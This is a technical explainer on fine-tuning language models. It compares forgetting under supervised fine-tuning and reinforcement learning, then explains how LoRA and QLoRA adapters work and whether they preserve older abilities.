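Suppose a model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer 0.2. If it samples many answers and keeps only the right ones, three quarters of them will be the common right answer and one quarter the rare one. A policy that fits this filtered set gives them 0.75 and 0.25. If a teacher always writes the rare right answer instead, SFT moves the policy towards giving it a probability of 1. Both policies are fully correct, but their reverse KL from the starting model differs:

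$$0.75 \log\frac{0.75}{0.6} + 0.25 \log\frac{0.25}{0.2} = 0.22, \qquad 1 \cdot \log\frac{1}{0.2} = 1.61$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no fully correct distribution has a lower reverse KL than the filtered one. They extend this to a whole training run, proving that a policy that repeatedly samples, filters and fits the result converges to the closest fully correct policy it can represent.

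The theorem assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and a class of policies with a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack. It also assumes that each update fits the filtered answers almost completely, whereas real training takes small gradient steps. In a policy with one adjustable score per answer, such a step raises each right answer's score in proportion to its current probability. The common answer's score in the example therefore rises three times as fast as the rare one's, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't stay at 3 to 1.

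There is another gap. The theorem is about reverse KL, but the best empirical predictor was forward KL. In this example, forward KL is infinite for any fully correct policy, because the starting model gives the wrong answer 20%. Leaving 1% for the wrong answer makes the two directions comparable:

| Policy | Common right answer | Rare right answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
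| Exact fit to filtered samples | 74% | 25% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Small gradient steps | 90% | 9% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| SFT on the rare answer | 0.5% | 98.5% | 1.52 | 3.15 |

Training on the model's own samples keeps it much closer to the original model than SFT on the rare answer does, whether measured by forward or reverse KL. But if the small gradient steps continue indefinitely, the model almost stops giving the rare right answer. Reverse KL then levels off at 0.51, while forward KL keeps growing. A guarantee about reverse KL therefore doesn't extend to forward KL, which predicted forgetting best, although the two predicted it almost equally well in the digit task.

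*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, a theoretical paper by Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), suggests how a teacher's choice among correct answers can cause errors elsewhere. A model might answer yes-or-no questions and have three ways to word each answer. The teacher is always correct, but always writes "yes" for the positive answer and varies between "no", "nope" and "never" for the negative one. SFT then raises the score of one token for the positive answer, but spreads the increase for the negative answer over three. Because the model outputs the token with the highest score, it can now say "yes" to borderline questions where the correct answer is no.

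For a simple one-layer classifier, Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors on an old task that the model had mastered, at least over a limited period of training. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness does not cause them if the model starts without a preference between wordings. Real models do have such preferences, so the proof only suggests a possible mechanism for them.

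### A second comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the SFT answers. After training each model on one task, they measured its average loss in score on the other tasks and on tests of mathematics and safety. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

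| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

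Chat ability followed the same pattern. The Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before fine-tuning, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown and zero after SFT on Countdown. The SFT model may have scored zero because it had started to answer every request like a number puzzle, in which case at least part of the drop was spurious forgetting.

These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it changed little except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Plain REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison within a group of answers, learned less than GRPO but usually forgot just as little. Chen and colleagues conclude that both methods forget little mainly because they use on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current policy.

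They also tested how recent the SFT answers have to be. SFT on only the correct answers from the starting model still caused much more forgetting than GRPO. When the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent.

The failure with answers from the starting model is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. Those answers are samples from the distribution that is closest under the theorem, and SFT on the closest labels worked best in the digit task. But training on data from a nearby distribution doesn't ensure that the model stays near it. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, the KL divergence was 39.3 after SFT on its own answers and 4.1 after GRPO. The training set held at most five answers per prompt, so the model may have kept fitting their exact wording after it had learned everything useful from them.

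### Cases in which SFT forgets less

Reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, contrary to a common intuition based on the KL divergence each one minimises. SFT minimises the forward KL from the example answers to the policy, which penalises the policy for leaving out anything in the examples. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the best policy, which penalises such omissions less. One might therefore expect it to abandon old behaviour more easily.

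Chen and colleagues used bell curves to study why some updates cause more forgetting than others. One curve represents what the model already knows, and another represents the new task. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old curve, and they stopped training once the overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9.

A model with a single bell curve has to move it away from the old position to reach the new one. In this case, SFT lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve and reinforcement learning lost 0.70, so the common intuition was right. When the model had two curves, one covering the old knowledge and one spare, SFT lost only 0.12 of the overlap. Reinforcement learning moved the spare curve to the new task and left the other almost untouched. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-curve case, which is plausible because they already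 produce many kinds of answers. But even with two curves, reinforcement learning began to forget when the new task was further from the spare curve.

Part of the difference may come from the training targets rather than the direction of KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models the old and new behaviours as two bell curves. In this model, SFT trains only on new data and ends up giving the old behaviour no weight. The reinforcement-learning objective targets a mixture that includes the old behaviour, but it can still fail in practice because once that behaviour becomes rare, a batch of samples may contain none of it.

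### Selective updates as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and rose to 48.3% with GRPO.

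The June 2026 version of their paper attributes this to selective updates. GRPO gets no learning signal from a question when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, whereas SFT always trains the model towards the given answer, even when the model would already give it or has no chance of producing it.

The other experiments give this explanation limited support. 1–0 REINFORCE caused little forgetting, even though it keeps training on questions that the model always gets right. SFT on a model's own correct answers leaves out every question that the model never got right, but it still led to a lot of forgetting. When Lai and colleagues removed the too-difficult questions before GRPO training, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although the training set was also only about half as large.

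Their results also count against a simple version of the on-policy explanation. With ReMax, another method that samples from the current policy, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell to 35.4% when it reasoned before answering. On one task, questions about pathology images, GRPO learned much less than SFT (41.3% against 62.2%), and learning less can itself reduce forgetting. The SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times higher than the reinforcement-learning runs.

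### The challenge from learning rates

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that settings like these explain much of the reported gap. They repeated one of the worst SFT cases from *Retaining by Doing*, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO on MMLU and lost essentially nothing on the older tests.

The same pattern appeared on a tool-use task with Qwen 2.5 7B. Developers usually pick the settings that score best on the new task, but with gentler settings the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use and kept 9.27 points more of its older abilities. Smaller batches help because the model gets more updates per pass through the data, which makes up for the smaller steps. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also found that lower learning rates reduce forgetting, but with diminishing returns.

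Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same score on the new task even after ten passes through the data. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes but not the batch size, which Joshi and colleagues also changed. Shenfeld and colleagues varied both learning rate and batch size, but their lowest SFT learning rate for language models was 0.00001, so lower rates might have narrowed the gap they reported.

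This challenge weakens the claim that on-policy data is necessary, but it doesn't contradict the claim about KL. Gentle SFT may retain more because it ends closer to the starting model. Joshi and colleagues also tested an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer guides the model's own attempts. This method was less sensitive to its settings than SFT, but it too could forget badly when they tuned it only for the new task. On-policy data seems to widen the range of safe settings, which helps a developer who can't test many.

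The choice of teacher also affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a larger Qwen model wrote the SFT answers. Another Qwen model trained on them forgot less than a Gemma model did, and even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on a test of graduate-level science. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens in the training examples that differ from the ones the model confidently predicts. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting in a pilot experiment. A model's own samples rarely contain them, so this result fits both the KL account and the advantage of on-policy data.

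### How reliable KL is as a predictor

Later work supports the basic ranking. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on mathematics moved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model furthest from its starting point and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO moved it little and caused little forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that several DeepSeek reasoning models kept almost all of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning.

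But KL predicts forgetting less well outside the original experiments. Across their two smaller models, three tasks and three methods, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting (R² of 0.27 for a linear fit). Within each task, GRPO always had the smallest KL and forgot least. Across tasks, however, a smaller KL did not always mean less forgetting. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO on Countdown reached a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points elsewhere, while SFT on the model's own MMLU answers reached a KL of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points. One reason may be that the KL of a whole answer adds up over its tokens, so tasks with long answers give larger values.

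Two other results seem to contradict the law but don't test it directly:

- In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), an SFT model and a model trained on its own answers with guidance from that SFT model drifted equally far, but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. The paper measured drift with a different statistic, not KL.
- Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than an SFT model despite a larger KL. They measured KL on the old tasks, not the new one, and the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model.

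For a developer, KL on the new task is most useful for comparing runs on the same data. There is no general threshold above which a model forgets.

### From correctness rewards to PPO and DPO

*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* used rewards for correct answers in their reinforcement-learning runs, not learned preferences. The theorem assumes that all correct answers are equally good, but a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. Suppose it gives the common right answer in the earlier example 1.0, the rare one 1.2 and the wrong one 0. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the rare answer, at a reverse KL of 1.61. SFT on the rare answer would move the policy just as far, even though here the policy trains only on its own samples. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the rare answer 71% of the time and the reverse KL is 0.69.

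The finding that GRPO forgets little without a KL penalty is a poor reason to remove the penalty from PPO with a reward model. On-policy training can cause forgetting even with a penalty, as it did with InstructGPT. PPO's clipping and small steps probably help, but on-policy training's tendency to find the solution closest to the original model is weaker when the reward scores some acceptable answers higher than others.

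The closest evidence on DPO is the SimPO result, which is indirect. DPO's reference model, which SimPO lacks, might keep the policy closer to where it started, although DPO's loss doesn't cap the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues also used a version of SimPO that doesn't divide by answer length, and their rejected answers came from another model. Thede and colleagues found that DPO caused less forgetting than further SFT, even though both can use old data.

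If the on-policy explanation holds for preferences, online or iterative DPO should forget less than DPO on another model's answers. A developer can check this on their own data by measuring forward KL. To do so, they sample answers from the reference model and average how much lower the log-probabilities of those answers are under the trained policy. PPO software usually reports reverse KL, which is less sensitive to the loss of answers that the reference model gave often.

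## How LoRA and QLoRA work

PPO and DPO each define a loss, which a developer can use to train all of a model's weights or only some. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen model in 4 bits per weight. Developers use both mainly to save memory, and whether adapters also preserve older abilities is a separate question.

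### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, and each layer multiplies its input, a vector $x$, by several of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep such a matrix $W$ fixed and add the product of two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank $r$ is 8. Then $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in $W$, which is 0.39% as many.

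The rank limits how an adapter can change the layer's output. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. Multiplying $x$ by $A$ gives one number, and multiplying $B$ by that number gives the change in the output. Every input therefore moves the output along the same line, by an amount that depends on the input. Rank 8 allows eight independent directions. Even at rank 1, $BA$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so an adapter can alter every entry of $W'$, but it can't alter them independently.

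Before training, $A$ contains random numbers and $B$ contains zeros. Their product is zero, so the model starts out unchanged. If both matrices started at zero, they would stay there, because the gradient for $B$ is proportional to $Ax$ and the gradient for $A$ is proportional to $B$. With a random $A$, the first step changes $B$, and later steps can change both matrices.

The constant $\alpha$ scales the adapter's effect. With $\alpha = 32$, the factor $\alpha/r$ is 4 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 64. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 terms, each with the same expected update at the first step. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so the first update has about the same size at any rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, gives this derivation and reports that learning curves for different ranks are almost identical early in training. In PPO experiments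 by Sun and colleagues, using the software's default $\alpha$ of 1 instead of 64 lowered the win rate by about 6 points.

Hu and colleagues expected small ranks to suffice because they believed that the weight changes in fine-tuning have a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, whose matrices can have a rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two was enough for their tasks. However, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues that it takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter to account for 90% of the variance in the weight changes from full fine-tuning. An adapter may still reach the same score as full fine-tuning by changing the weights differently.

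### What training keeps in memory

A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Training all its weights takes far more memory, because Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for each one. In a common set-up, each trained weight takes 2 bytes for itself, 2 for its gradient, 8 for the running averages and 4 for a more precise copy. The table applies these figures to the full model and to a rank-16 adapter with about 40 million trained weights, used on all the matrices in the model's layers.

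| Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 14 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Adapter, gradients, running averages and precise copies | 98 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Total | 112 GB | 14.6 GB | 4.1 GB |

*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) also gives a figure of over 100 GB for full fine-tuning at this size. Full fine-tuning without the precise copies takes about 84 GB. All these totals exclude activations, the intermediate results needed to compute gradients.

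The 3.5 GB is a lower bound. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) lists about 5 GB for the 4-bit version of LLaMA 7B. In the same example, a small adapter took 26 MB, while the gradients of its inputs took 567 MB for a single training sequence, or 18 MB when intermediate results were recomputed instead of stored. Lowering the rank therefore saves very little memory, so it makes more sense to choose the rank by how well the model learns.

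LoRA also saves some computation. For each matrix, full fine-tuning does three multiplications that take about the same amount of computation: one for the output, one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and one for the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the third with two much smaller ones, so it needs slightly more than two thirds as much computation. LoRA saves less time in PPO, because the policy still has to generate its answers token by token.

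### QLoRA's 4-bit base

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero. Dettmers and colleagues designed a format called 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), whose values divide such a curve into portions of about equal probability. The values are about 0.08 apart just above zero and 0.28 apart at the upper end.

The NF4 values run from −1 to 1, so the software splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value. If that value is 0.08, a weight of 0.021 becomes 0.2625, which the software rounds to the nearest NF4 value, 0.246. Multiplying by 0.08 to recover the weight gives 0.0197, an error of 0.0013. Across a range of models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged 27.4 with NF4 and 34.3 with 4-bit integers.

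*Double quantisation* reduces the memory used by the scaling constants. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. QLoRA stores these constants in 8 bits each, with one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. This saves about 0.3 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model.

*Paged optimisers* deal with short peaks in memory use, such as when a batch with a very long text would exceed the GPU's memory and stop the run. When GPU memory runs out, the software moves Adam's running averages to the computer's main memory and brings them back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues found that this didn't slow training for a 65-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 16, but they did not establish when it would.

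During training, the software converts each block of frozen weights back to 16 bits whenever a layer needs it. The gradient passes through these converted weights to reach the adapters in earlier layers, but only the 16-bit adapters change. Training the 4-bit weights directly would hardly work, because a single training step is usually so small that rounding would cancel it. In the example, the next value above 0.0197 is 0.0270.

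With these techniques, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB GPU. Ordinary full fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 GB. Average MMLU accuracy over four LLaMA sizes and two datasets was nearly the same with NF4 (53.1%) as with 16-bit LoRA (53.0%). For the largest models, the researchers compared QLoRA only with LoRA, not with full fine-tuning. They also trained only on example answers, even when a dataset contained human preferences, so these results don't cover PPO or DPO.

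### One base model for several roles

If DPO training starts from the frozen base, the same weights can serve as both models: the policy when the adapter is on and the reference model when it is off. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* page gives DPO as an example of this use. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, storing one copy of the weights instead of two takes 14 GB rather than 28 GB. The model still has to run once for each role, so this doesn't reduce computation.

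PPO can save more memory because it uses up to four models. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes a set-up in which the policy and the reward model are separate adapters on one base model, which can be loaded in 4-bit or 8-bit precision.

Switching off the adapter gives the wrong reference model if the adapter contains earlier training. If a developer trains an adapter on example answers (SFT) and then continues with DPO on the same adapter, switching it off gives the base model from before SFT. The reward margins then don't start at zero, and DPO measures drift from a model that may not follow instructions. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* suggests loading the SFT model twice, which is inefficient, or merging the SFT adapter into the base and training a new adapter on top. A developer can also keep the SFT adapter as a second, frozen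 adapter for the reference model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains how to hold several adapters on one model and switch between them.

In QLoRA, the reference model is the 4-bit base model. Developers usually want this because the policy and the reference model share rounding errors and start out identical. If the reference model were in 16 bits, the KL penalty or the margin would also include the effect of rounding.

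There is limited evidence that PPO works as well with an adapter as with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues' LoRA model won 47.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while a published model trained by PPO with full fine-tuning won 46.7%. But Sun and colleagues didn't have the resources for a full fine-tuning run of their own, and their model had trained for 100 steps, compared with the equivalent of 40 for the published one. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, states that LoRA can match or slightly outperform full fine-tuning in PPO, apparently based on this experiment, but the comparison is too uneven to support that claim.

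### Merging an adapter into the model

After training, a developer can compute $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and store the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original and no longer needs LoRA software. Subtracting $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ restores the original weights, apart from small rounding errors.

Keeping adapters separate also saves storage. With rank 4 on two matrices per layer, Hu and colleagues' adapters for GPT-3 took up 35 MB each, compared with 350 GB for a full copy of the model. One server can hold many adapters and use different ones for different users. *Tina* (2025), which presents a small reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, points out that a separate adapter also lets users switch the reasoning behaviour on and off.

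With QLoRA, the choice of base affects the merged model. The adapter learned to work with the rounded weights, so there are several options:

- **Keep the 4-bit base and the adapter separate.** This is the model that training produced.
- **Convert the 4-bit weights to 16 bits and add the adapter.** The result is nearly the same model, but it takes 14 GB.
- **Add the adapter to the original 16-bit weights.** A course page, APXML's *merging lora adapters with base models*, recommends loading the base in 16 bits for merging. The model is then slightly different from the trained one, for better or worse, because the rounding errors are gone.
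- **Round the merged weights to 4 bits again.** This saves memory but can erase part of the training. If the adapter adds 0.002 to the weight of 0.0197, the sum of 0.0217 is still closest to 0.0197 and rounds back to it.

A developer should therefore test the version that users will get, not only the one that came out of training.

Merging can also cause a mismatch between sampling and training during reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) merged their adapter into the weights before each round of sampling, because the sampling software didn't support the adapter. The training code kept the adapter separate, so the two programs computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. PPO's ratio then isn't exactly 1 even before the first gradient step. Morris and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the samples,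 with a cap on the sample weights.

### How small an adapter can be

*LoRA Without Regret* examines when an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning. To test this for reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, using a simple policy-gradient method similar to GRPO. They avoided Qwen models in this test because their pretraining data had already improved their maths. They tuned the learning rate for each rank, and even rank 1 matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. In a later test with Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set, training progressed almost identically at all ranks.

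"LoRA Without Regret" explains this by how little information the training provides. The reward indicates only whether an answer is right, which is at most one bit. A run with about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has about 3 million trained numbers, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits.

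The one-bit limit follows from the form of the update, which is the gradient of an answer's log-probability multiplied by that answer's advantage. The policy samples the answer without access to the reward, so only the advantage can carry new information about which answers are right.

In SFT, by contrast, the model learns from every token of an example. Language-model datasets contain roughly one bit per token, so 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens hold about 10 million bits, more than the rank-1 adapter can store. This is an upper limit on what the adapter needs to store, since a model can learn from examples without memorising them. In the SFT experiments, high-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary post-training size, while lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then learned more slowly.

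The good results also depended on the settings:

- **Learning rate.** The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps. At the start, $B$ is close to zero and changes to $A$ have little effect, which may be why short runs need a higher rate. The researchers have no full explanation for the factor of ten. One theoretical estimate gives a factor of 64 for a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers.
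- **Layers.** Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Thinking Machines Lab found this much worse than adapting the larger feed-forward matrices (MLPs), which process each token separately. A rank-256 adapter on attention did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLPs, though each had about a quarter of a billion trained numbers. Dettmers and colleagues also needed adapters on all layers to match full fine-tuning.
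- **Batch size.** In one SFT test with 10,000 examples, LoRA fell further behind as batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help.

### Replications and exceptions

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the article, reports a GRPO run on a 3-billion-parameter model in which a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in average training reward over 500 steps. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on small datasets, in both SFT and reinforcement learning, again with a learning rate about ten times higher for LoRA. Baseten (2025), a model-hosting company, tested SFT on clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind while rank 8 and above kept up, which fits the expectation that low-rank adapters have limited capacity.

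Morris and colleagues trained far fewer numbers than a rank-1 adapter has. They froze the main directions of each weight matrix and trained a few numbers, shared across layers, that control how to recombine them. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, after reinforcement learning, but only to 83% after SFT. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on the same test. The gain is clearer across six maths tests, where the model averaged 40.3 before training, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Since 26 bytes can't hold new mathematics, the training probably made the model use skills it already had.

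In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found a failure that the capacity argument doesn't predict. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on very hard maths problems, using the same settings for all ranks. Ranks 1 to 32 scored between 76% and 79%, and full fine-tuning scored 77%. Rank 64 scored 73%, but rank 128 fell to 4.7% and rank 256 to 2.3%. Larger batches made the problem worse. Thinking Machines Lab had trained the same model at rank 128 without a collapse, so the cause is probably rank combined with other settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and the length of training. In a single run on logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%.

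Enough adapter capacity therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, because training also has to find a good solution. And when LoRA is said to match full fine-tuning, this often means only that the difference was within the noise. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a comparison with 10 to 20 runs per method in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Most reinforcement-learning comparisons couldn't detect a gap that small.

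### Whether the argument carries over to preferences

*LoRA Without Regret* tested rewards for correct answers, not learned preferences, but the argument needs only a small change to cover PPO with a reward model. If a reward score has 256 distinguishable levels, it carries at most 8 bits. InstructGPT's 256,000 sampled answers would then provide at most about 2 million bits, which would still fit into a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model.

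DPO's labels also contain little information. Given the two answers, a rater's choice between them adds at most one bit, so the 126,000 preference pairs that Thede and colleagues used provide at most 126,000 bits. But in offline DPO, the answers often come from other models, and their text contains information that the policy doesn't yet have. At an average of 300 tokens per answer, those pairs would contain about 76 million tokens. The policy doesn't learn all of this, because much of what the two answers share cancels out in the update, but it can pick up the style or facts of the chosen answers, and several passes over the same pairs can teach it their exact wording. The capacity DPO needs could therefore lie anywhere between what reinforcement learning needs and what SFT needs.

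The argument fits online DPO better because the current policy writes both answers, so the new information comes from the labels, as in reinforcement learning. Neither Thinking Machines Lab nor the replications tested either form of DPO. Developers do use small adapters for DPO. For example, *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes DPO on 8,000 pairs with a rank-16 adapter that trains 0.4% of the model's parameters. That shows the method is practical, but without a full fine-tuning run for comparison, it doesn't show that rank 16 was enough. A developer can check by training at two ranks, such as 16 and 64, with the best learning rate for each, and comparing the two policies' accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

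## Whether LoRA and QLoRA reduce forgetting

Many developers expect LoRA to limit forgetting. The usual argument has three steps:

1. A low-rank adapter makes only a small change to the weights.
2. A small change to the weights keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was.
3. A model that behaves much as before keeps its old abilities.

LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning in experiments. But LoRA models also often learn less, so a fair comparison is between models that do equally well on the new task.

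### Rank and the size of an update

An adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change a layer's output, but not the size of the change. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) makes the difference easy to see. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, $v_i$, multiplies it by the *singular value* $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along another direction, $u_i$. A matrix's largest singular value, its *spectral norm*, is the length of the longest output it can produce from an input of length 1.

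Here are two possible updates to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Each update's overall size is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values.

| Update | Singular values | Largest change in output | Overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | one of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rank 4,096 | all 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The rank-1 update is much larger by either measure. Multiplying an adapter's matrix $B$ by 100 makes its update 100 times larger without changing the rank. In practice, the update's size depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the scaling factor $\alpha/r$.

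Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, give an example using RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in hidden words. It originally filled in 61.6% of hidden words correctly in text from books. After they trained a plain LoRA adapter to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing, this accuracy fell to 3.8%. With an adapter of the same rank but capped singular values, it fell only to 32.0%. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, was 3.39 for the plain adapter and 0.94 for the capped one.

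An adapter's spectral norm doesn't fully explain forgetting either. When Wi and Park trained a plain adapter to classify film reviews as positive or negative, its norm reached 12.12, over three times that of the sentence-comparison adapter. Yet the model kept 32.4% accuracy on its original task, compared with 3.8% after the sentence-comparison training.

### From weights to behaviour

Small weight updates also don't reliably keep a model's behaviour similar. In the digit experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, the size of the weight change was a poor predictor of forgetting. Some changes to a network's weights alter its behaviour a lot and others hardly at all, so a small update can cause more forgetting than a large one.

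There is better evidence linking similar behaviour to preserved abilities, at least when "similar" means a small KL divergence on the new task. But similar answers to the training prompts don't guarantee similar answers to other prompts. If LoRA does protect old abilities, it probably does so by keeping this divergence small, which a developer can measure.

Because the base model's weights are frozen, switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly. A company could therefore use an adapter for legal letters and the original model for everything else. But an adapter trained on preferences is usually meant for all requests, so it stays on. If it makes the model worse at translating French, users get the worse translations even though the original weights are intact.

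### LoRA and full fine-tuning on code and maths

Biderman, Portes and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). In some runs, they continued pretraining the 2023 base model Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In others, they trained the same base model with SFT on about 110,000 question-answer pairs for code or 395,000 for maths.

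"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" compares full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the matrices in the model's layers, for several lengths of training. It measures learning with HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). It measures forgetting by the average score on three older benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

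Scores in the table are in percent. LoRA has rank 256, except for the score marked with an asterisk, which comes from rank 64. New-task scores are each method's best, and the scores on old tests often come from longer runs.

| Training | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Old tests, full | Old tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, SFT | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9* |
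| Maths, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Maths, SFT | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA kept more of the old abilities in every row, but the difference was large only for code. Part of that difference arose because LoRA learned less, and higher-rank adapters both learned and forgot more. After four passes through the code examples, the rank-64 adapter scored 41.7% on HumanEval and the rank-16 adapter 35.8%, both well below full fine-tuning.

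To compare models at equal learning, Biderman and colleagues plotted scores on the new task against scores on the old ones for every length of training:

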